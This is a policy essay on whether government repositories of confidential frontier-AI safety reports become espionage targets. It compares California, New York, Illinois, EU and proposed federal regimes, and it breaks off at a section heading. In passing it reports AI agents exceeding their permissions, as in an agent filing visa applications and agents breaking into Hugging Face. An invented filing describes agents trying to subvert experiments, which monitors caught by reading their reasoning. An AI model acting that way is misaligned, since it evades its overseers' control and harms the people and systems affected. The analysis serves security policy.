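# Government Repositories of Mandated AI Developer Reports as Espionage Targets

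## What do AI developers report to governments, and what protects the reports?

Several governments now require the companies that build the most advanced AI systems to file confidential reports on the risks of those systems and on accidents involving them. Foreign intelligence services might well try to steal these reports from the governments that hold them, because AI companies guard their methods closely and rival states would like to catch up with them.

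California already collects such reports. The largest AI developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets out in writing. Developers must also report serious incidents to the office. Cal OES receives both kinds of report through a web portal. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* is the portal's public page, where private citizens can also report incidents.

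The duty comes from SB 53, a California law of September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones, with yearly revenue above $500 million, must submit the quarterly summaries. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading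 its developer's or user's control.

An incident report in California can be very short. It has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any contents for the quarterly summaries, so companies can choose how long and how detailed to make them.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their risk assessments for internally used models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, lists the concessions the bill's author made to meet opposition. One was to remove these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and replace them with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. If companies had published the assessments, nobody would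 need to steal them, though companies would no doubt have redacted the sensitive parts.

Filings like these are mandated reports, meaning information that a law or an official order obliges a developer to give a government body, mostly in confidence. The body that receives them is the receiving agency, and the store where it keeps them, in one system or several, is a repository. The concern is that a repository becomes a honeypot, used here to mean a store so valuable that it attracts attackers, though security engineers often use the word for a decoy planted to catch intruders. SB 53 does not single out AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. How valuable repositories become depends partly on whether governments add this subject to the reports they require.

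### Why a records exemption does not stop an intruder

Two clauses of SB 53 protect the reports. One exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request a state agency's documents. The other requires the Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know the information", and to protect those summaries from "unauthorized access".

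The exemption is a confidentiality rule, which limits what the agency may release. If a journalist requests one of the reports, a records officer can cite the exemption and refuse, and the journalist can at most go to court. An intruder bypasses the records officer by logging in with an employee's stolen password, exploiting a flaw in the portal's software, or paying a staff member to copy files. The exemption has no effect on who holds a password, whether the files are encrypted on disk, or whether anyone checks the access logs. Stealing government files is already a crime, and a foreign intelligence officer willing to commit it will not be deterred by a confidentiality provision in the Business and Professions Code.

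If anything, the exemption makes the repository a more valuable target, because confidentiality is meant partly to encourage companies to write frankly, and frank reports are more useful to a spy. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that incident reports grow more sensitive as they grow more useful, because a candid one may lay out exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer focuses on companies' fear of plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors, but companies also have reason to fear foreign intelligence services. This doesn't justify dropping the exemption, because without it companies would report as little as they could and the regulator would learn very little. However, an agency that promises confidentiality also has to protect the reports from theft.

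Stopping an intruder takes security controls, which are technical, physical or personnel measures that prevent or detect theft. The handling clause in SB 53 comes closer to being such a control than the exemption does, but it only requires controls and leaves the Office of Emergency Services to work out which ones.

The handling duty also covers fewer reports than the exemption from public requests. It applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". Read literally, it would not cover a report that a model already on the market had caused a disaster, even though that report would be exempt from public request. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may also send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public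 safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. But the sharing provision puts no handling duty on the recipient, so each transfer creates another copy under whatever protection the recipient has. The drafters sensibly left the three-monthly summaries out of the documents that officials may share under this provision.

### The other reporting regimes

New York and Illinois have followed California closely. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three statutes use the same core template, with similar definitions, thresholds and structure.

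Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law gives rulemaking power to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the office will run two reporting channels. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists four items that a critical safety incident report to the office must contain. They are the same as California's, but the deadline is 72 hours instead of 15 days. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also counts wider access to incident reports among the law's improvements on SB 53. Wider access may well improve public oversight, but it makes the reports harder to keep secret, because every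 additional reader is another person a spy could recruit and another account a hacker could take over.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act, SB 315, in early July 2026. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its main novelty, compulsory audits by outside firms, starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers will send summaries of internal-use risk assessments to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They will send incident reports to both that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains, so two offices will hold each report from the start. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) mentions confidential reporting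 channels among the act's features.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets out the details. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a signatory commits to sending a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. This is far more than California's short and plain statement, and a long incident would produce a series of reports. Article 78 of the AI Act requires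 the authorities that receive them to keep them confidential, request only the data they strictly need, protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, and delete it once they no longer need it.

The US federal government was late to demand incident reports from AI developers, and it acted hastily when it did. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told officials that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just created, responded by demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and stated that "this notification and remediation process is not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted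 that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement also does not cover how the government would store or protect what companies send.

The task force adopted its charter the following week, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is in charge of building the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

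A day after the meeting, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls. According to Hoefer, the agencies recommend keeping tamper-resistant logs, analyzing root causes, writing after-action reports, and setting up channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to all three agencies.

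By November, task force officials were advising agencies to cap penalties for the next 12 months or longer to encourage companies to report serious security incidents. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), published by the Chinese finance site 金融界, reports this advice and describes the underlying accord between the White House and the AI companies as non-binding. The federal scheme is therefore neither fully mandatory nor fully voluntary. If the penalty cap works, the government will collect more reports, and more candid ones, possibly before anyone has decided where to store them.

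| Regime and status | Who files | What | When | To whom | Confidentiality rule | Security duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Large frontier developers; for incidents, all frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use; critical safety incidents | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; 24-hour notices to police or another suitable authority | Exemption from the Public Records Act | "All necessary precautions" to enforce need to know and prevent unauthorized access, for internal-use reports |
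| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, through one of two reporting channels | Within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Statute on California's template | Statute on California's template; the new office can make rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Large frontier developers | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; critical safety incidents | Summaries regularly; incidents within 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents also to the Attorney General | Confidential reporting channels | Statute on California's template |
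| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; the Code is voluntary) | Providers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents, with chain of events and root cause | Within 2 to 15 days; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | EU regulators | Article 78 duty of confidentiality | "Adequate and effective" cybersecurity; deletion of data no longer needed |
| US federal, Super Intelligence Force (announced October 2026; system still in design) | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | The task force, through a system that Michael is to build | None in the October statement | None in the October statement |

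The US government has collected reports from AI developers before. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the Biden administration was about to make developers disclose their safety test results under that act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The requirement rested on an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Any reports developers had sent by then stayed with the government unless someone deleted them.

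### The proposals

Current reporting regimes collect fairly little information, mainly because they define incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models had done it during an internal evaluation. State laws did not cover this kind of event, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, cited it as proof that the country needs better requirements for sharing information. Proposals to close the gap would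 all give governments more information.

The most developed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The bill lapses with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes before then. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports from developers nationwide. Large frontier developers would send the same quarterly summaries as in California. All frontier developers would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. The bill drops California's conditions about injury, so any theft of model weights or loss of control would count.

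The bill would also require two kinds of material that California does not collect. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, a sort of outside auditor for catastrophic risk. At least every six months, the auditor would send the Under Secretary a report that includes every "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" it found in the company's defenses against such risks. If a finding stopped being true between reports, the auditor would have seven days to send a supplement.

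Redactions are the other addition, and for a spy perhaps the more tempting one. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let a developer black out parts of the documents that it must publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. In California the full version stays with the developer, which has to keep the missing parts for five years. Under the federal bill the developer would also transmit an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary. The passages that every frontier developer in the country had judged too sensitive to print would thus end up with one office. (The bill is not quite consistent here. For the yearly compliance audit, a separate clause has the developer send the Under Secretary the redacted version.)

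The protections in the bill do not line up well with this material:

- Incident reports and risk summaries get a handling clause that repeats California's wording almost exactly, and it covers both kinds. They get no specific exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law. The Under Secretary would have to fall back on FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
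- The auditors' reports do get a specific FOIA exemption. The Under Secretary must also write rules within 180 days that provide "a secure method for submission" and a process for handling sensitive information securely.
- The unredacted copies fall outside both the handling clause and the specific FOIA exemption. They would have to rely on the phrase "other sensitive information" in the provision on secure submission, if it stretches that far.

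This looks more like a drafting accident than a decision, and an amendment of a few lines could fix it. The bill seems deliberately written, however, to let any state attorney general opt in to receive copies of the incident reports, the risk summaries and the auditors' reports. The Under Secretary may write rules for sending them securely but does not have to, and the need-to-know duty binds only the Under Secretary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would also override closely related state laws, such as the California, New York and Illinois statutes. States that lost their own reporting schemes this way could still get copies of the federal reports.

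The drafters addressed security in one place, the rules for compliance audits. A developer may require its auditors to read documents only on its premises and may forbid them to take notes, make copies or remove anything, but no comparable restrictions apply to the government.

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a different plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It is a policy blueprint, not a draft statute, and it differs from other plans by proposing a program of reports on AI research automation. ARI reasons that automation could speed up progress until AI advances faster than any regulator can review it. The companies now hold the evidence on whether this is happening, and they have reasons to keep it private. The program would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have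 spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Each developer would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of its research AI does. The filings would rely mainly on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories. Softer estimates, such as how many hours of a human researcher's time the AI's work was worth, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also report how closely people supervise the work, including the proportion of the AI's output that a person examines.

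ARI modeled the schedule on the 10-Q and the 8-K, the quarterly and event-driven reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes each 10-Q for investors to read, which leaves nothing in it to steal, but ARI wants public summaries in only one of its four categories, the one on safety, evaluation and oversight. The rest would stay confidential and grow by at least four filings per developer each year. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but the blueprint has no provision for what would then happen to the filings.

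IFP, a Washington think tank, has also asked Congress to legislate for transparency about automated AI research. Its recommendations cover risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the specifications developers write for their models' behavior.

### What the texts require of the agency

ARI's blueprint calls for the filings to be "held under security controls commensurate with their sensitivity", with FOIA exemptions for trade secrets and proprietary information. As a principle, this improves on California's wording because it ties the strength of the protection to the value of what is stored. But someone has to decide how sensitive the filings are before choosing the controls, and the blueprint doesn't assign that job to anyone. ARI concedes that the specific statutory language will matter, and a bill based on the blueprint could assign it.

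California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions". This is a very demanding standard, since a breach by a foreign intelligence service would presumably mean that some necessary precaution was missing. But nobody can check compliance before a breach, because SB 53 lists no measures, requires no inspection, sets no deadline, and lets the office judge for itself what is necessary. The FRONTIER Act would create the same problem at the Department of Commerce. The EU's Article 78 is no more precise about what "adequate and effective" means, but it also includes a duty to delete, which an auditor could verify. Deletion protects reports because nobody can steal them from an agency that no longer has them. SB 53's reporting sections, the FRONTIER Act and the blueprint do not specify when the agency must destroy anything.

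None of these four texts names a technical standard for the agency's systems. The omission is defensible, because technical standards go out of date faster than statutes and federal agencies must follow government-wide information security rules whether or not a bill mentions them. But those rules leave the agency to rate how much harm a breach of its own systems would do, and an office that sees the reports as routine paperwork could rate that harm as low.

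There is also little money for protecting the reports. The reporting sections of SB 53 provide no funding for the Office of Emergency Services. The FRONTIER Act has the Under Secretary charge large frontier developers fees, but only enough to cover the registration scheme, and the bill appropriates nothing for keeping the reports safe. ARI asks for dedicated funding for the government's examiners but gives no figure and doesn't mention the repository. IFP proposes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, but this would fund the center's work as a whole. New York comes closest to a solution. The New York State Senate describes the state's new office as funded by fees on developers, so the office would have income it could spend on security.

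SB 53's reporting sections, the FRONTIER Act and the blueprint do not require the government to tell companies about a breach of their reports. General law may not require it either. California's breach-notification statute for state agencies, for example, concerns personal information, and a company's risk summary may contain hardly any. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that found an intruder in its model weights would have 72 hours to inform the Under Secretary, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of delay. The bill would not require the Under Secretary to notify developers after finding an intruder in their reports. Developers would have good reason to want that notice, since an incident report can describe weaknesses that the company has not finished repairing.

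## What would a spy learn from the reports?

Details of unrepaired weaknesses are the most obvious thing to steal from a store of incident reports, but a repository could also hold useful indicators of a developer's progress and the technical methods behind it. Indicators of progress are figures that show how far the developer has got and how fast it is moving, such as the share of its research that AI now does.

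Current laws mostly collect information about weaknesses: flaws the developer has not fixed, safeguards that failed, and details of incidents. The auditors' findings that the FRONTIER Act would send to the Department of Commerce also fall into this category. ARI's quarterly filings would consist largely of indicators. Nobody proposes to collect methods as such, but the FRONTIER Act would probably collect some through unredacted copies of developers' public documents.

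### Who could use the information

A foreign intelligence service would use indicators mainly to advise its own government. Suppose a rival government learned that AI did half of the research at the leading American developer, twice as much as six months earlier. It could better judge how much to spend on chips and how hard to push its own developers. If the two countries had agreed to slow down, it could also check whether the Americans were complying.

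A rival company would use indicators for planning. If a developer has moved a fifth of its computing power to AI agents that do research, the move has presumably worked, and the rival can copy it without testing it first. A trader could profit from early information about spending or the timing of the next model, at least if the developer or its parent is publicly traded, as Google DeepMind's parent Alphabet is. Criminals could do little with indicators except sell them or threaten to publish them.

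Fewer parties could use a stolen method, and a trader would have almost no use for one. An intelligence service would rarely use a method itself, but it could pass it to AI developers at home, who could build it into their next model. A rival company could also build it into a model, but would risk a lawsuit over trade secrets, and could learn the method more safely by hiring away a researcher.

Almost any thief could use a weakness described in a report. An intelligence service could exploit a flaw in the developer's security to break in and copy model weights, which are worth far more than the report itself. A criminal could use a failed safeguard to get a model's help with fraud or hacking, or could blackmail the company. A trader could sell shares before news of a serious incident came out. A rival company would find little use for a weakness, except perhaps to alarm the developer's customers.

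ARI wants developers to report what proportion of the AI's output a person examines. That figure indicates how far automation has gone, but it also reveals a weakness. If people examine a tenth of the code that AI writes, someone who wants to plant a backdoor in that code knows that nobody is likely to read it.

### What makes a method worth stealing

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organization RAND, gives the fullest account of how methods leak. It grades both attackers and defenses on five-step scales. The defenses are meant to protect algorithmic insights, defined as novel techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These can apply to a model's main training, the cheaper adjustments developers make afterwards, or ways to run the finished model faster and better. The definition excludes model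 weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

These insights account for much of AI's progress. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power ("compute") needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. At that pace, a stolen method that doubled efficiency would save the thief about eight months of the field's ordinary progress.

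Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks:

- Size: a spy can memorize a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- Access: the more employees need an insight for their work, the more people and machines an attacker can target.
- Medium: an insight may exist in code, in a design document, in slides for the company's leadership or only in researchers' heads. Often it exists in several of these at once, and each is open to a different kind of theft.
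- Observability: outsiders can work out some insights from the product. Anyone could notice the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model.

An insight's value also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage before a better technique replaces it or someone else discovers it independently, which can take weeks or years.

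Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop said the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is such a compact idea that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A receiving agency therefore can't make its filings safe just by keeping them short, because a page limit that would keep out a training pipeline would still leave room for an idea like the transformer.

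A thief who steals a training method, however, still needs compute, data and skilled engineers to train a model with it, whereas a thief with a model's weights can run the model straight away, given suitable chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before its publication could have greatly improved every language model they were able to train, and the advantage would have compounded over each generation of models. A thief who couldn't train language models could only have sold the technique to somebody who could, or used it for some narrower purpose.

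Better methods helped the Chinese company DeepSeek make up for a lack of hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks despite using an order of magnitude less training compute. The company reported only $5.6 million in compute costs for V3's final training run, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. So the thieves to worry about most are states whose developers already have many chips and engineers, though fewer than they want.

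Adjustments made after the main training are an exception. They tend to be cheap, so a small team could apply a stolen method to a model whose weights anyone can download. A filing that described a new method of this kind would be useful to criminals as well as states.

RAND's account is based on a literature scan and the judgments of 20 experts, and it does not estimate the damage from the theft of any particular insight. It supports the claim that a short description of a method can be very valuable, but it doesn't show how often such descriptions would appear in government filings.

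### The metrics a regulator might ask for

What a spy would learn depends on what regulators ask. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of possible questions about AI research automation. It proposes 14 metrics and grades how sensitive each would be to share. It also suggests that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, and names the four metrics in italics below as promising candidates.

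| Sensitivity | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Low | AI's scores on tests of research skills; surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work |
| Low to moderate | Controlled comparisons of AI, humans and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; gains in compute efficiency; how researchers spend their time |
| Moderate | *Capital share of R&D spending* |
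| Moderate to high | Defects in AI-generated work; *AI subversion incidents*; number and performance of researchers; lists of what AI systems may do without approval |
| High | *AI use in high-stakes decisions*; *distribution of compute* |

The compute distribution metric shows how much compute a company uses for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for running AI internally and for serving customers. A shift toward internal use, especially relative to customer use, suggests that AI is doing more of the research. Chan and colleagues grade this metric high because it shows a company's resources relative to its competitors and how productive its research is. A sudden change in the mix could also be a sign of a new research strategy.

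Capital share is the percentage of a company's R&D spending that goes to compute. It should rise as AI takes over work from people, although it also rises when chips get more expensive or the company starts a bigger training run. Its grade is only moderate because it exposes no techniques, but a spy could combine it with other figures. If analysts had already estimated that a developer spent $8 billion on compute for R&D, a stolen filing showing a capital share of 80% would let them infer that it spent $10 billion on R&D in total, including $2 billion on salaries and everything else.

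To measure AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model, a company would survey its staff. Staff would tick boxes for what the AI did, such as proposing options, supplying analysis or making recommendations that people adopted almost unchanged. They would then rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. The ticks and ratings are indicators, but the survey could also include optional comment fields, and a researcher who explains there why the AI's suggestion was so good may well give away a method.

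The count of subversion incidents covers attempts by AI systems to undermine the company's real research, for example by sabotaging experiments, inserting backdoors into code or manipulating test results. A summary could give only the number and severity of these attempts. The full record of each incident would also include its context, its probable cause and how the company detected it. Somebody who wanted to hijack one of the company's AI agents would want to know how the monitoring works, so the full record is a security risk even when the monitoring caught the attempt.

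The grades mostly reflect concerns about competition and embarrassment, and an intelligence service would rank some of the metrics differently. Lists of what AI systems may do without approval are not among the four candidates for confidential reporting, but a detailed list would show an attacker who had taken control of an agent roughly what it could do without being challenged. The metric on researchers' performance might be even more useful to a recruiter of spies if the filing named the researchers. Publishing how often AI-generated work has defects might hurt a company's reputation considerably but tell a thief little, unless the filing described security holes that were still open.

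### An invented quarterly filing

Suppose a large frontier developer had to file the eight lines below. The company and figures are invented, and the grades are rough judgments of how useful each line would be to someone who stole it soon after filing.

| Line in the filing | Foreign intelligence service | Rival company | Criminal | Trader | Stays valuable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI led 31% of research work, up from 24% last quarter | High | Medium | None | Medium | One or two quarters |
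| 2. Compute use: 24% training, 30% experiments, 20% AI agents doing research, 26% customers | High | High | None | Medium | Six months to a year |
| 3. Compute made up 82% of R&D spending | Medium | Medium | None | Low | A year or more |
| 4. AI recommendations settled 5 of 12 decisions about large training runs | Medium | Medium | None | Low | Two or three quarters |
| 5. The compute needed to match last year's model fell by 35% | Medium | Medium | None | Low | Two or three quarters |
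| 6. AI agents tried to subvert three experiments; monitors caught all three by reading the agents' reasoning | High | Low | Low | Medium | Until the monitoring changes |
| 7. A filter against requests for hacking help fails in very long conversations; repair due in six weeks | High | Low | High | Medium | About six weeks |
| 8. Training of the next model starts in March | High | High | None | High | Until March, or an earlier announcement |

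Timing matters most for line 7. A criminal who read it on the day of filing would have six weeks to exploit the flaw, but one who read it a year later would probably find that the company had fixed it long before. ARI's plan for extra filings after a material change would give an intruder more recent information than quarterly filings alone. Line 3 would stay useful much longer, because a company's spending pattern usually changes gradually. Each line would also be more valuable to a thief who could compare it with the same line from other developers.

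Line 5 is the most likely to become a more damaging leak. A rival could learn from it that the company has become more efficient, but not how. Suppose an engineer adds one sentence: "Most of the gain came from skipping practice problems that the model already solves every time." AI researchers already know this trick, but suppose only this company had found it.

By RAND's criteria, the sentence would be very hard to protect. Anyone could memorize it in a few seconds. Before the filing, perhaps 20 engineers knew the trick, and now every official with access to the repository can read it. The filing also puts into plain English what was in the company's code, so an intruder can find it with a text search. Outsiders probably could not have worked it out from the finished model. The trick would help any developer that trains models on practice problems, and it would stay valuable until someone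 else thought of it. For a rival company or an intelligence service, the added sentence raises line 5 from medium to high.

Even a careful engineer could write it. An examiner who sees a 35% drop has good reason to ask for the cause because, as Chan and colleagues point out, efficiency gains can come from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. Only some of these would suggest that AI was speeding up the research. A fuller answer is more useful to both the regulator and the thief. But the examiner mainly needs to know the type of cause and whether AI found the improvement. "A change in training method, proposed by an AI agent" answers both questions without describing the method.

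### How much is already public?

A skeptic could object that a spy need not steal what developers already publish, and this objection is strong for indicators. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also includes snapshots of how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. In June, the company had reported that code contributed per engineer per day had grown eightfold. Anthropic cautions in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

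Outsiders also publish figures on developers' compute. According to You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total compute that Anthropic and four other leading developers use. If Anthropic had filed line 1 of the invented report, a thief would have learned little from it that regular readers of technology news didn't already know.

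But companies choose what to publish and can stop. According to Chan and colleagues, many frontier developers stopped disclosing in 2024 how much compute they used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Even a company that favors openness withholds a good deal. When Anthropic released its measurements of the speed of AI development, it argued that the public should know as nearly as possible what developers know (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Less than two months later, it removed most of the best evidence from an outside assessment of the same subject.

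The assessors came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic showed them measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That conclusion is public, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

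This is the best available evidence of what a confidential filing could add, because it compares the public and private information about one company at one time. But Anthropic made the redactions and had commercial reasons to remove too much. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain how to interpret it. A foreign analyst with a stolen copy and nobody at the company to question would find this even harder.

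Sometimes the confidential version of a report adds very little for a spy. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The difference matters to a regulator deciding whether a company has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time. A foreign government, however, would learn nearly the same thing from "just under two" as from "perhaps slightly over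 two".

Developers rarely disclose a flaw before fixing it, so a reported weakness like the one in line 7 would be new to almost any thief. Plans like the one in line 8 would be new until the company announced them. The law would also make every covered developer answer the same questions, so a spy would learn more from the filings of companies that publish little than from Anthropic's. Chan and colleagues warn that a company that fears government intervention may understate how much of its research it has automated, so stolen figures could still mislead a spy.

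## Does keeping the reports in one place raise the risk?

A thief who breaks into one developer gets that company's secrets, but a thief who breaks into a regulator may get filings from every company it oversees. This is why a repository might become a honeypot. The argument has five steps:

1. The filings are valuable to foreign intelligence services and other thieves.
2. They are worth more together than apart, because a thief can compare the companies.
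3. Attackers put more effort into richer targets.
4. The agency is easier to break into than the value of its files warrants.
5. Collecting the filings therefore raises the expected harm from theft.

Few people have argued publicly that keeping frontier developers' reports in one place raises the risk, and fewer have answered that argument. Despite its title, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI panic is building the ultimate honeypot* (2026) concerns mandatory board disclosures and liability for software supply chains. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, treats the security of the reports as an open research problem. It describes a threat in which someone attacks a company just so that confidential information ends up in the report the company then has to file. The attacker would still need to get hold of the report, so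 the attack would work best if the agency publishes too much or guards its files badly.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They think most of the risks of disclosure are manageable if developers publish only summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside experts over secure channels. That would keep the details from competitors who read public reports, but it wouldn't stop a spy who targets the regulator.

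People have argued this question more directly about software flaws. In 2023, 56 experts objected to a draft of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act that would require software publishers to report unpatched flaws to government agencies within 24 hours of their being exploited. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter urging reconsideration of the vulnerability disclosure requirements* warned that dozens of agencies would have access to a real-time database of such flaws, "a tempting target for malicious actors". EFF, a digital rights group that joined the letter, stressed that telling more people about a flaw makes it more likely that someone will exploit it. Splitting up the database helps if the danger is how much it holds, but a single database that few people can read may be better if the danger is how many people have access.

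The EU still built a central online tool, which ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, describes in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, so it is too early to know whether the experts were right.

### How well does each step hold up?

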